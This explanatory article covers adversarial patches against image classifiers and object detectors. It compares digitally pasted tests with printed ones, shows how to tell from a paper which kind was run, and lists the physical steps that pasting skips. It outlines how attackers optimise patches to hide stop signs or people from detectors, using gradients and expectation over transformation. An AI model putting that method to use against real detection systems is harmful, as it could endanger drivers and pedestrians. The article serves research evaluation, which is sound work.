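# Digitally pasted patches versus printed objects in adversarial patch evaluation

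## Adversarial patches and the two ways of testing them

An adversarial patch is a confined pattern optimised to make a vision model err when the pattern appears in the scene. To people, it often looks like garish abstract art. The name comes from *Adversarial Patch* (2017), by Brown, Mané and colleagues at Google. They photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and VGG16, an image classifier, labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker on the table and photographed it again, the label changed to "toaster", with 99% confidence.

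Earlier attacks mostly added faint noise to one particular image, changing its pixels, often all of them, by amounts too small for a person to notice. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a photograph of a stop sign that a network labels as a speed limit sign once the noise is added. Such noise normally works only on the image it was made for, and the attacker has to change the pixels before they reach the model, although Alexey Kurakin and colleagues found in 2016 that some of these images still work after being printed and re-photographed. With a patch, the attacker doesn't try to hide the change, but replaces the pixels in one region and leaves the rest of the image alone. One patch can therefore work in many scenes, and an attacker can attach it to an object with tape.

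### What the models output

An image classifier takes a whole picture and returns a probability for each possible label. An object detector must also locate the objects in the picture. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov et al., 2018) describes the output of YOLO v2, a detector used in many patch papers. The network divides the picture into a 19 by 19 grid and proposes five boxes for each cell, 1,805 in all. Each box has a position and size, a probability that it contains any object, and a probability for each of 80 classes.

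The objectness score is the probability that a box contains any object. (Eykholt and colleagues call it "box confidence", but here confidence means the score for a named object, such as "stop sign 0.92".) Software multiplies the objectness score by the probability of the most likely class, discards every box whose product falls below a threshold, and then removes near-duplicates. To hide a stop sign, an attacker has to keep the "stop sign" score below the threshold in every box, even as the camera moves and the sign shifts between grid cells. Other patches are designed to make the detector report an object that is not there.

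### How someone makes a patch

To make a patch, an attacker starts with a square of random pixels and adjusts them to reduce a loss, a number that falls as the attack improves. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes a cardboard patch about 40 cm square, designed to hide the person holding it from YOLO v2. The most effective version used a loss that combined the highest objectness score in the picture with two terms favouring smooth colour transitions and printable colours.

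They ran the detector over a set of pedestrian photographs to locate the people. They pasted the current patch onto each person, ran the detector again and computed the loss. They then used back-propagation to compute the gradient, which measures how strongly, and in which direction, the loss responds to a change in each pixel of the patch. They changed the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, kept the detector's weights fixed, and repeated the process.

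Computing that gradient requires white-box access, meaning that the patch maker has the model, including its weights, and can differentiate through it. Makers without this access commonly optimise the patch on another model and hope that it also works on the target, but often it does not. In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) used white-box access to a detector called Faster R-CNN to make patches, each meant to produce a false detection of a chosen object, such as an apple or a suitcase. With the patches pasted into photographs, Faster R-CNN reported the chosen object 50% of the time, while SSD, a detector not used to make these patches, did so 4% of the time.

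A pattern optimised for one exact view tends to stop working when the camera turns a little or the light changes. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which comes from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. The maker optimises the average effect over many random variations instead of the effect in one picture. In the version that Brown and colleagues used for their toaster sticker, the patch is

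$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\; t \sim T,\; l \sim L}\big[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

Here *A(p, x, l, t)* is the photograph *x* with the patch *p* pasted at location *l* after a transformation *t*, *ŷ* is the label the attacker wants, and 𝔼 is the average over random photographs, transformations and locations. Thys and colleagues rotated their patch by up to 20 degrees either way, rescaled it, added noise, and varied its brightness and contrast. The method can also work on real objects. Athalye and colleagues used it to colour a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier then labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

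All of this optimisation happens inside a computer. Until someone prints it, the patch is a block of numbers that software writes into photographs.

### Two measures of success

Attack success rate is the share of test images in which the attack achieves its stated aim. Eykholt and colleagues filmed an adversarial stop-sign poster indoors, and YOLO v2 failed to report a stop sign in 202 of 236 video frames, a success rate of 85.6%. Detectors also miss bare signs, particularly distant ones, so this rate has to be compared with a baseline. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) subtract the failure rate without the patch from the failure rate with it. If a detector misses 10 of 100 bare signs and 60 of 100 patched ones, the patch accounts for 50 percentage points of the 60% failure rate.

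*Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) defines average precision (AP) as the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mean average precision (mAP) as the mean of the APs for the separate classes. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Both are measured at a given confidence threshold, and moving the threshold traces the curve. A predicted box typically counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half the area the two cover together.

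Suppose a test set contains four stop signs. The detector returns four boxes, which in descending order of confidence are correct, correct, false and correct, and it misses the fourth sign. Precision at the three correct boxes is 1, 1 and 3/4, and each adds a quarter to recall, so average precision (AP) is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/4, or about 0.69. If a patch hides the sign in the second box, the remaining boxes are correct, false and correct. AP then drops to (1 + 0.67)/4, or about 0.42, and a stronger attack would lower it further.

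In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) pasted the patch of Thys and colleagues onto pedestrians and tested YOLO v2. Without a patch, the detector's AP was exactly 100, the maximum, but only because they took its own output on the clean photographs as the truth. AP was 24.97 with the patch and 92.23 with a control patch of random pixels. The control shows that covering part of a person lowers AP by about eight points whatever the pattern, so the other 67 points of the drop are due to the pattern of the Thys patch.

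### One stop sign, tested twice

In a pasted test of a patch meant to hide stop signs, for example, the tester might collect 1,000 stored photographs in which the position of each sign is known. A script resizes the patch, perhaps rotates or darkens it, and writes its pixels over the sign's. The tester runs the detector on each photograph with and without the patch. If it detects all 1,000 unpatched signs but only 400 of the patched ones, the patch's success rate is 60%. Anyone with the same files, code and random settings can reproduce this result.

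For a printed test, testers first have to make the patch. Eykholt and colleagues printed a stop sign at full size, cut out the two bars that carried the pattern, and used the remaining sheet as a stencil to position the bars on a real sign. Testers then film the object at various distances and angles, with the patch on and with it off. The two sets of pictures never match exactly. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) attributes this to small shifts in viewpoint, light, vehicle position and camera motion, and therefore compares average scores over frames, whereas a pasted test could compare the same image with and without the patch.

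### Why researchers paste

The most obvious reason to paste patches digitally is sample size. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) pasted 10 patches into 5,000 photographs each and ran the resulting 50,000 images through 127 models. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) prepared 14,651 road signs in street photographs so that software can paste any patch onto them. Printed tests are far smaller. Braunegg and colleagues printed 60 patches on card, gave them to 20 volunteers and asked each volunteer to photograph three of them in at least five public places. Over a summer, this produced 1,011 photographs, with a median of 15 per patch. With 15 photographs, a single picture changes a patch's success rate by almost seven percentage points. A more recent printed test, in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), used 540 phone images covering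 30 patches, three distances and five light levels.

Printed tests are also hard to repeat. Hingun and colleagues note that research groups photograph their patches at different angles and distances, in different light, and sometimes use different printers, so nobody can compare results across papers. Bagley and colleagues made their test repeatable by replacing the print with a screen and the people with life-sized cardboard cut-outs of celebrities, but this meant they no longer tested a printed patch.

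Physical tests are also slow. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, borrowed or rented four recent car models and drove them past patched signs at 5 mph. Someone had to swap the signs by hand and drive back to the start each time. Three runs per sign took more than two hours per car. They estimated that 30 runs, a common rule of thumb in statistics, would take at least ten hours, and by then the daylight would have changed too much for a fair comparison.

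They did all this on the roof of a parking structure with no other cars or people around, and kept the patches out of sight of public roads. Researchers cannot responsibly test an attack by hiding a stop sign at a working junction. Yuan and Zhang likewise say that taking many repeated real-world captures is often unsafe in driving settings.

Convenience probably matters as well, because anyone who has optimised a patch already has working code for pasting it. Thys and colleagues scored their patch on new photographs, using the same pasting procedure and random transformations that they had used to make it. Such a test includes only the kinds of variation that the optimisation averaged over.

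### What a pasted figure leaves open

Many papers therefore report a precise figure for the pasted patch and little or nothing for the printed one. Thys and colleagues computed AP only on pasted patches. For the printed version, they showed video footage and judged that it "seems to work quite well". *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) lists their result in a table of earlier attacks as a fall in AP from 100% to 25.5%, next to a remark that the patch is a 40 cm print, so a reader could easily think the AP was measured on the print. The same table lists DPatch, a 2018 attack that cut a detector's mAP from 65.7% to zero, as digital-only.

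Braunegg and colleagues treat the success rate of pasted patches as an upper limit for printed ones, on the view that real conditions can only lower it. Some measurements fit that view. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), pasted patches lowered the average confidence of object detectors from 0.97 to 0.66, while the same patches in print lowered it only to 0.90.

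Yuan and Zhang attached printed patches to seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a binder, and photographed them. They compared the photographs with versions in which the patches were pasted onto computer reconstructions of the scenes, seen from the same camera positions. The overall success rates look similar, at 45.26% for printed patches and 51.72% for pasted ones. But from less than a metre away and more than 45 degrees off to the side, printed patches succeeded 0.19% of the time and pasted ones 59.85%. Beyond three metres and nearly head-on, printed patches did better, succeeding 24.70% of the time against 13.89% for pasted ones. Errors in the reconstructions may explain part of that reversal. If the reversal holds up, the success rate of pasted patches is not a dependable upper limit for printed ones.

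## How to tell from a paper what was actually tested

A result from a digitally pasted patch can be higher or lower than one from a printed patch, so a reader first has to find out which kind the paper reports. The title seldom shows which, because researchers often call an attack "physical" if they designed it for the physical world, even if they never built it. The methods section is more useful. For each experiment, the reader can check whether the real target was in front of a camera, whether anyone printed the patch, whether the patch was on the target, and whether the camera photographed the patch. These answers distinguish five types of test.

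| Type of test | Real target in front of the camera | Patch on paper, vinyl or cloth | Patch physically on the target | Camera photographs the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stock-photo paste: software inserts the patch into dataset images | No | No | No | No |
| 2. Target-photo paste: software inserts the patch into the tester's own photographs of the target | Yes | No | No | No |
| 3. Flat print: the tester pastes the patch, prints the whole picture and photographs the print | No, only a picture of it | Yes | No | Yes |
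| 4. Screen or projector: a display or a beam of light shows the patch at the target | Yes, or a stand-in | No | Yes, as light | Yes |
| 5. Printed test: the tester puts a printed patch on the object | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Semi-physical" has no fixed meaning. Here it covers types 2 to 4, in which some steps are real and the tester simulates or skips the rest. These tests have little else in common. For example, a target-photo paste involves a real target but no printing, whereas a flat print is tested without a target.

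It is better to classify each result than each paper, because one paper often contains several types of test. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, present AdvAD, a way of making patches that also work on detectors the maker had no access to. They pasted AdvAD patches into stock photographs, rendered them onto trucks in a driving simulator called CARLA, photographed printed pictures that already contained the patch, and placed printed patches in real scenes. But all of their mAP figures come from the stock photographs. (A simulator test belongs with type 1 in the table, since every step happens in software, although the simulator does give the patch the same perspective as the truck.)

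### Pasted tests

DPatch is a clear case of a stock-photo paste. In *DPATCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) pasted a square of 40 by 40 pixels, by default in the top left corner, into images from Pascal VOC 2007, a public dataset with 20 labelled classes. They reported an mAP of zero for YOLO on these images, although their scores for the individual classes average about 3.4%. They called the patch "very practical to implement real-world attacks" because it is small and works anywhere in the image, but they did not evaluate it physically, as Guesmi and colleagues note in their survey.

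*Benchmarking and deeper analysis of adversarial patch attack on object detectors* (Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues, 2022) points out that DPatch's pixels were never kept between the minimum and maximum colour values an image can have. Software can calculate with a red value above the maximum, but no printer can produce that colour and no camera can record it, so printing the patch would have exposed the problem.

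Labarbarie and colleagues made their own DPatch for YOLOv2, clipped its pixel values to the allowed range and pasted it into Pascal VOC photographs. The detector's AP for people fell only from 76.13% to 71.42%. They also used a different patch size and only photographs where the patch overlapped no person, so clipping may not explain the whole difference from the original result. They add that Lee and colleagues later studied DPatch under feasible physical conditions, but the well-known near-zero AP figures come from digitally pasted patches.

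The same experiment shows why a reader should check what kind of error an AP figure counts. The patch of Lee and colleagues lowered AP for people from 76.13% to 10.56%, mostly because the detector reported people on the patch itself, rather than because it missed real ones. When Labarbarie and colleagues ignored those false detections, AP was 74.36%, so the detector was still finding almost all the people it had found before.

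Pasting a patch onto a stock photo can show that the pattern disrupts a detector when the detector receives the exact pixels the software wrote, but not that a camera would capture those pixels from a printed patch. More careful pasting, as in the REAP benchmark of road signs, comes closer to physical conditions but is still a digital test.

Testers who paste the patch into their own photographs of the target at least get the right camera, distances and background, and they learn how well the detector finds the bare object from each position. The pasted half of Yuan and Zhang's experiment, with its reconstructed scenes, comes close to this. But the patch still isn't printed, lit by the room or photographed through the lens, so pasting into target photos alone gives no better evidence about ink or lighting than pasting into stock photos. It is much more useful when someone also prints the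 patch and photographs it from the same position, which makes a matched pair.

### Flat prints

In the first physical test of AdvAD, Zhu and colleagues printed pictures with the patch already in them and photographed the flat prints to see whether the effect survived printing and imaging. Guesmi and colleagues describe two similar tests. In one, Jan and colleagues printed whole adversarial images and photographed them at angles up to 60 degrees on either side, in steps of 15 degrees. In the other, Xiao and colleagues tested TAP, an attack on face recognition, by printing photographs of faces that already had the patch over the eyes.

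These tests include ink, paper and a camera, which no pasted test does. But the target is printed too, so the car, the road and the patch are all on one sheet, at the same distance and under the same light. If the camera moves to the side, everything on the sheet narrows by about the same amount, whereas a patch on a real car door can turn almost edge-on while the bonnet stays in full view. Shadows on the car fall on the patch only if the software drew them there.

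Printing can also make the car harder to recognise, which would make the attack look stronger than it is. A fair test with a flat print therefore needs a second print of the same picture without the patch, photographed in the same way.

### Screens and projectors

Bagley and colleagues used a screen and cardboard celebrities to compare patches in front of a camera without reprinting each patch and fixing it in exactly the same place. In a laboratory with controlled lighting, they filmed six of the cardboard figures from 2 to 9 metres away, at angles of up to 45 degrees to either side and up to 20 degrees above or below. They took the detector's highest score in each frame and averaged these scores for each patch. As controls, they repeated the procedure with a black screen and with random pixels.

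The screen stays in place when the patch changes, so this protocol can compare patches fairly. It also uses a real camera at real distances and viewing angles. The patches mostly lost their effect as the camera moved away, but the curves had large spikes, which Bagley and colleagues attributed to factors such as ambient light and losses in the imaging process. A pasted test would probably have missed much of this irregularity.

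The protocol can't measure how printing changes a patch. Bagley and colleagues dropped the non-printability score (NPS), a penalty on colours that a printer can't reproduce, because they didn't need it on a screen. A screen also gives off its own light, so it doesn't darken with the room as paper does. The protocol doesn't test the effect of creases in a shirt either, because a cardboard figure is flat.

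They also tried two patches on real people in harder poses. They could repeat each pose only roughly, so they warn that the scores of corresponding frames are not directly comparable. It is unclear from the text whether these people carried a print or a screen, so a reader can't tell whether this was a type 4 or a type 5 test.

In their discussion, they say they also ran physical tests on detectors other than the one they used to make the patches, but the results were "not good enough to be reported". They give digital results for seven such detectors in a table. So when a paper has only digital figures for a claim, the researchers may have tried the physical test without success.

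In some attacks, the screen is the device the attacker would use rather than a substitute for a print. Guesmi and colleagues describe one such attack, in which Hoory and colleagues mounted screens on the side and rear of a car and switched patches as the surroundings changed. YOLOv2 missed the car in about 90% of the frames. Testing with the screens leaves out no step of that attack, and the same is true of testing projected patches with a projector. Neither kind of result is direct evidence about a patch on paper.

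### Printed tests

The second physical test of AdvAD belongs to type 5. Zhu and colleagues put printed patches into outdoor scenes with vehicles, mixed scenes with people and vehicles, and indoor scenes with people. Every step was real, but they published only example pictures. These show that the patch can work in print, but not how often it does. They write that AdvAD "consistently achieves high attack success rates" in the physical world, but they don't report a rate, the number of images, the printer or the camera.

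In these scenes, Zhu and colleagues compare a target with the patch to a target without it. They describe no control patch here, although the scenes needed at least a plain white sheet. Their pasted tests included three control patches, which proved useful. On images from MS COCO, another public dataset, the average mAP of three detectors was 28.32% with AdvAD and 50.48% with a plain white patch.

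A description of a printed test is far more informative when it gives the material, the number of people and the result for each version. Guesmi and colleagues report that Zolfi and colleagues attacked face recognition with a patch in the form of a face mask, which they made in paper and in white fabric and had 15 men and 15 women wear. Recognition accuracy fell from 74.83% to 5.72% with the paper mask and to 4.61% with the fabric one.

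Even when researchers print a pattern, they may test it on a stand-in for the real object. To test DAS, a camouflage pattern for vehicles, the researchers printed the pattern, cut it out and stuck it on a toy car. The test included the effects of ink, light and a camera, but not the size, paint or surroundings of a full-sized car.

### How common each type is

There seems to be no reliable count of how many patch attacks have been tested physically. The closest is in the survey by Guesmi and colleagues, whose comparison tables record whether each attack has been tested in the physical domain. Across five tables, 51 of 69 entries are marked as tested and 18 as untested, but many of these attacks use clothing, projected light or stickers on the camera lens. Of the 20 entries that the survey classes as patches, 12 are marked as tested.

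The survey covers only attacks that count as physical, which leaves out much of the purely digital work, so its results don't show that 60% of all patch papers contain a printed test. A tick can also stand for very different tests. TAP has one for its flat prints, and the patch of Thys and colleagues has one although they computed AP only on pasted patches.

Some entries are also unreliable. DAS has a tick in one table and a cross in another. The attack of Jan and colleagues has a cross, although the text describes how they printed and photographed their images. Another column, for the type of physical test, lists DPatch as "Static", although DPatch had no physical test.

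Bagley and colleagues judge that many earlier studies evaluated patches mainly digitally, and that their physical tests were usually limited and qualitative. The examples here fit that impression, which is not based on a count.

Recent evaluations of defences (methods that find or neutralise patches) rely heavily on pasting. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* made 94 patches and pasted each into 1,000 stock photographs, producing 94,000 images. Its printed test had 540 images.

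This imbalance can affect which defence or training set looks best. The researchers retrained NAPGuard, a defence that locates patches in an image, and tested it on pasted patches of a design called AdvCloak. The detectors' AP was 52.21% with the original NAPGuard, 73.16% after it was retrained on the new pasted images, and 43.85% after it was retrained on APRICOT, Braunegg and colleagues' collection of photographs of printed patches. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* attributes the lower score with APRICOT to that dataset's limited generalisation. That may be right, as APRICOT is small and its patches have a different aim, but the test images were also pasted, which favoured a defence trained on pasted images. A test on printed patches might have narrowed or even reversed the gap.

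### Signs of a pasted test

The number of images is often the quickest clue. The thousand or so photographs in APRICOT took a summer to collect, so tens of thousands of "physical" images almost certainly came from software. A total that is a product, such as 94 patches times 1,000 photographs, is an even clearer sign. Video is the main exception, because one minute at 30 frames per second gives 1,800 real images. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so they provide much less evidence than 1,800 separate photographs.

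Units are another clue. A printed patch has a size in centimetres and a distance from the camera in metres, while a pasted patch is measured in pixels. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* gives an image size of 416 by 416 pixels for its pasted set, with patches of 30 to 80 pixels for the attacks that create false detections. Software also labelled every patch, which is easy when the same software pasted it. Dataset names such as INRIA-Person, MS COCO and Pascal VOC also suggest pasting, unless the authors used those images only to make the patch and tested it elsewhere.

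The colours in the figures can also help show whether a patch was pasted or printed. A real print looks yellower under a lamp, bluer in the shade and paler where light reflects off it. If a patch has identical colours in every frame, it is almost certainly pasted, and a reader can check this with the colour picker in any image editor. Varying colours don't prove that a patch was printed, because pasting code often changes brightness and contrast at random. But such code usually changes the whole patch evenly, while real light often falls across it unevenly.

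Wording is less reliable. Verbs such as "apply", "place" and "attach" can describe either taping up a printed patch or pasting one in with software. The description of the 94,000 pasted images, for instance, includes "attaching the patch to each person". Names mislead too. AdvCloak and AdvTshirt began as designs for clothing, but in that dataset they are pasted in digitally. Labarbarie and colleagues write that the overall rating in their framework measures "the real impact in physical conditions", although they tested only digitally pasted patches. Zhu and colleagues' "realistic deployment augmentation suite" consists of random cropping, geometric changes and lighting changes applied in software while the patch is being made.

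Finally, a reader can look for mentions of a printer, a type of paper and a camera. Their absence strongly suggests that the patches were pasted digitally but doesn't prove it, since Zhu and colleagues printed their patches and named none of the equipment. When the methods section is unclear, it is safest to assume the reported figure comes from pasted patches, because researchers who print and film a patch usually say so.

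## What pasting does to an image and which physical steps it skips

Software pastes a patch into a photograph that a camera has already processed and saved. A printed patch is in the scene when the camera takes the photograph, so the lighting, lens, sensor and camera software all affect how it looks in the image. Most differences between pasted and printed tests come from when the patch is added.

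### How software pastes a patch

The software first determines where to place the patch *p* in the photograph *x*. Brown and colleagues used a random position in each photograph, while Thys and colleagues used a fixed position relative to the box around each person.

Next, the software resizes and turns the patch to fit. *T* stands for this transformation and *T(p)* for the patch after it. In a simple version, *T* moves the point (*u*, *v*) of the patch to

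$$\begin{pmatrix}u'\\v'\end{pmatrix} = s\begin{pmatrix}\cos r & -\sin r\\ \sin r & \cos r\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}t_x\\t_y\end{pmatrix}$$

where *s* is the scale, *r* the angle of rotation, and *t*<sub>x</sub> and *t*<sub>y</sub> the shift. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CAAP*, use this version in an attack on systems that identify people by their palms. It keeps a square patch square. On a sign seen from the side, the far edge of the patch should be shorter than the near one, and for that the software needs a perspective warp, which it can compute from four points on the sign. *T* can also change the brightness and contrast of the patch.

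The software then builds a mask *m*, a grid the size of the photograph with 1 wherever the patch goes and 0 everywhere else. The mask gives the patch its shape, which in CAAP is a cross. Finally the software combines the two pictures:

$$x' = (1 - m)\odot x + m \odot T(p)$$

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and *x'* is the finished picture. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the same formula without the *T*. Where *m* is 0, the photograph stays as it was. Where *m* is 1, a patch pixel replaces the old one, and its value doesn't depend on whether the old pixel was in sun or shadow. Warping can leave fractions such as 0.5 along the edge of the mask, which mix patch and photograph over only about a pixel.

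Finally, the software clips the result to the allowed range of values (a step the original DPatch lacked) and resizes the picture for the model. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) made 300-by-300-pixel patches, pasted them at a fifth of the person's height and used a detector that takes 640-by-640-pixel pictures. If a person is 400 pixels tall in a photograph 1,280 pixels wide, the patch shrinks from 90,000 pixels to 6,400 when it is pasted, and to 1,600 when the picture is resized for the detector. So a pasted patch also loses fine detail, but through resizing rather than a lens.

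### What happens to a printed patch

Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *PADetBench*, a benchmark of physical attacks in a driving simulator, write a digital attack as *f(x + δ)*, where *f* is the detector and *δ* the pattern that the attacker adds. For a physical attack they write

$$f\big(x + \mathcal{T}_{P2D}(\mathcal{T}_{D2P}(\delta))\big)$$

The inner transformation, digital to physical, turns the pattern into an object. The outer one, physical to digital, turns the object back into pixels. For a patch that replaces pixels, the same idea gives

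$$x' = (1 - m)\odot x + m \odot \mathcal{T}_{P2D}(\mathcal{T}_{D2P}(p))$$

A pasted test uses *T(p)* in place of both transformations. In a printed test, they include these steps:

1. **File to ink.** The printer converts each colour value into amounts of ink, and substitutes another colour for any that it can't produce.
2. **Ink on a surface.** Paper, vinyl or cloth absorbs the ink, gives it a matt or glossy finish, and lies flat or bends with the object.
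3. **Light on the surface.** Sun, sky and lamps light the print, other objects cast shadows on it, and a glossy print reflects some light like a mirror.
4. **Objects in front.** An arm, a branch or a lamp-post may hide part of the print, and over long distances haze changes its colours.
5. **Lens.** The lens blurs the picture slightly, or badly if it is out of focus.
6. **Sensor.** Each sensor element averages the light that falls on it and adds some random noise.
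7. **Camera processing.** Software in the camera reconstructs full colour from the sensor's readings, removes noise, balances the colours and often sharpens the picture.
8. **Compression.** The camera discards some detail to make the file smaller.
9. **Model.** Software resizes the picture and runs the detector on it.

Steps 1 and 2 turn the digital patch into a physical object, and steps 3 to 8 turn the physical scene into a digital image. A pasted patch skips all eight and goes straight from the file to step 9. The photograph around it went through steps 3 to 8 when it was taken, so the patch is the only part of the finished image that no camera recorded.

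The notation of Lian and colleagues is a little misleading because it applies the camera to the pattern alone. A real camera records the patch and the scene together, and may set its exposure based on both. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) allows for this with a formula that, rewritten in the notation used here, is *y = f(C(R(p), e))*, where *R* is the printer, *e* the surroundings, *C* the camera and *y* the detector's output.

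Even a printed patch may have been designed without accounting for the camera. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) points out that earlier physical attacks were designed as if the light, optics, sensor and processing would all preserve the pattern.

### One patch in the shade

Shade is the easiest of the missing steps to put into numbers. Most image files store colours in sRGB, a standard in which the stored value isn't proportional to the amount of light. Nayuki's *sRGB transform library* gives the conversion. For a stored value *v* above 10, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the linear light *L* is

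$$L = \left(\frac{v/255 + 0.055}{1.055}\right)^{2.4}$$

Suppose a patch has a light area with a pixel value of 200 and a dark area with a pixel value of 50, and someone sticks the print on a road sign that receives 30% of the light falling on the rest of the scene. Converting the pixel values to linear values, multiplying them by 0.3, and converting back gives the pixel values in the photograph.

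| | Light area | Dark area | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in the patch file | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| Linear light, fully lit | 0.578 | 0.032 | |
| Linear light at 30% | 0.173 | 0.0096 | |
| Value in a photograph of the print | 116 | 25 | 91 |
| Value after plain pasting | 200 | 50 | 150 |

This assumes ideal ink, so that in full light the camera would record exactly 200 and 50. It also assumes the exposure is fixed for the rest of the scene. If the camera brightened the picture to suit the sign, the lost contrast would come back.

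White paint on the same sign would have a value of about 149 in the photograph, but the light area of the pasted patch has a value of 200. Ordinary paper in that shade could not be brighter than the white paint. Hingun and colleagues show stop signs with this fault and describe patches pasted without a lighting adjustment as too bright.

A detector works from differences between pixels, so the contrast lost in shade usually weakens the pattern. Pasting a patch without shading it tends to make an attack look stronger than it is, and this bias grows as the object gets darker relative to its surroundings. The bias may disappear on a fully lit sign.

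Correcting for even shade takes simple arithmetic, but the software needs the right two numbers for each sign. For values above about 26, dimming the light to 30% is the same as computing *v'* = 0.61*v* − 5.5. This has the form *αP + β* that Hingun and colleagues use, with *α* and *β* estimated separately for each sign.

A shadow that covers half the patch takes more than two numbers to model, and it adds an unplanned edge to the pattern. *R-PGA* (2026), a method for designing adversarial camouflage, deals with this by optimising only the surface's own colour, or albedo, and modelling direct light, light reflected from other surfaces, and blocked light separately. Plain pasting treats the numbers in the patch file as the colours a camera would record.

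### Which way the other missing steps push the result

An image file can describe nearly 16.8 million colours, and no ordinary printer can reproduce them all. The CSS Working Group, which writes web standards, notes that a device with a limited gamut, or range of colours, cannot produce very saturated ones. Optimised patches often contain many saturated colours, so pasting them usually makes the attack look stronger than it would be in print.

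Brown and colleagues suspected something similar when their printed patch fooled a phone app only if it filled much of the picture. They wrote that this might be because they hadn't optimised the patch for printing. But the app also ran a model that they hadn't used to make the patch, so printing may not be the cause. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on attacking models that control robots, shows a pasted patch and its print side by side, and the two look clearly different.

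**Glare.** A reflection adds light to both dark and light areas, which brightens the dark ones most. If it adds 5% of full white to the shaded patch in the example, the values become 130 and 69, and the difference falls from 91 to 61. So leaving out glare normally makes the attack look stronger too. A glossy sticker is an exception if its glare hides part of the object, because the detector may then miss the object whatever the pattern. A control patch printed on the same material would show whether this had happened.

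Bending hardly matters on a flat metal sign, but on a shirt, folds hide some parts of the pattern and distort others, so a test with a flat pasted patch will usually give too high a success rate. *DAP* (Guesmi et al., 2024) added simulated creases when making a clothing patch, because most earlier attacks ignored how cloth deforms as people change pose. The patch reached a success rate of up to 82.28% in digital tests and 65% in physical ones. But these figures come from different detectors, YOLOv7 and YOLOv3-tiny, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much printing lowers the success rate.

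**Partial occlusion and placement.** Software usually draws the patch last, on top of everything, including an arm or a bag strap that would be in front of a real print. This helps the attack in two ways: the detector receives the whole pattern, and it loses part of the arm, which might have helped it to recognise a person.

Software also puts the patch where the maker intended every time. In the pasted tests of Thys and colleagues, the people the patch failed to hide were those on whom it was off-centre. They found that holding the printed patch in the correct position mattered a good deal, and a person walking around with a sheet of cardboard will not always hold it in the right place.

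**Blur.** Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, tested whether shrinking an image accurately simulates distance. They photographed printed pictures from 4 to 40 metres away and compared the photographs with shrunken digital copies. The error of the shrunken copies rose from about 0.11 at short range to 0.16 at long range.

They attribute the mismatch to haze, which shifts colours towards the colour of the sky, to blur from the sensor and the filter in front of it, and to the camera's own filters, such as sharpening. Haze and blur remove contrast and fine texture, so a distant pasted patch tends to do better than its printed version. *We Can Always Catch You* (2021) also notes that digital patches have very fine edges that a camera can't fully capture.

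Even plain averaging works differently in the two tests. If the areas with values 200 and 50 are fully lit stripes too thin for the camera to separate, the sensor averages their light and the photograph has a value of about 150. Averaging the stored numbers in software gives 125.

**Noise.** *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* describes a laboratory test in which three cameras photographed an unchanging scene every 30 seconds. On average, 78% of the pixels differed from one photograph to the next, though this count includes pixels that changed by a single level. A few pixels changed a lot, and the largest change between two photographs averaged about 75 levels. For a patch with large, bold shapes, leaving out noise probably makes the attack look only slightly too strong. Noise should matter more for fine patterns and in dim light.

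Camera processing can make a patch more or less effective. Wei and colleagues used six cameras to photograph a person carrying a printed patch of the kind that Thys and colleagues designed, taking 20 pictures with each camera. The patch succeeded in none of the iPhone's pictures and in seven (35%) of those from a Canon, though these are small samples.

They also simulated four camera settings in software. The same kind of patch, pasted, had a success rate of 19.7% without the simulation and 22.9% to 38.3% with it. Part of that rise did not come from the patch's pattern, because the rate for a control patch of random noise also rose, from 7.3% to as much as 14.9%. Subtracting the control's rate leaves an effect of 12.4 percentage points without the simulation and 14.4 to 23.4 with it. In these results, leaving out camera processing made the patch look too weak, although Wei and colleagues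 write that such processing inherently weakens attacks.

An attacker can even exploit the processing. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* includes it in the optimisation and produces attacks that target individual camera types.

**Compression.** Wei and colleagues tested JPEG compression as a defence against three versions of their own patch. With pasted patches, it changed the detector's AP by less than one percentage point. With printed patches, it raised the attack success rate of two versions from about 70% to about 90% and lowered the third's from 95.8% to 93.3%. Each rate comes from 120 photographs, so the rise is probably not due to chance, but this isn't enough evidence to assume that compression always helps an attack.

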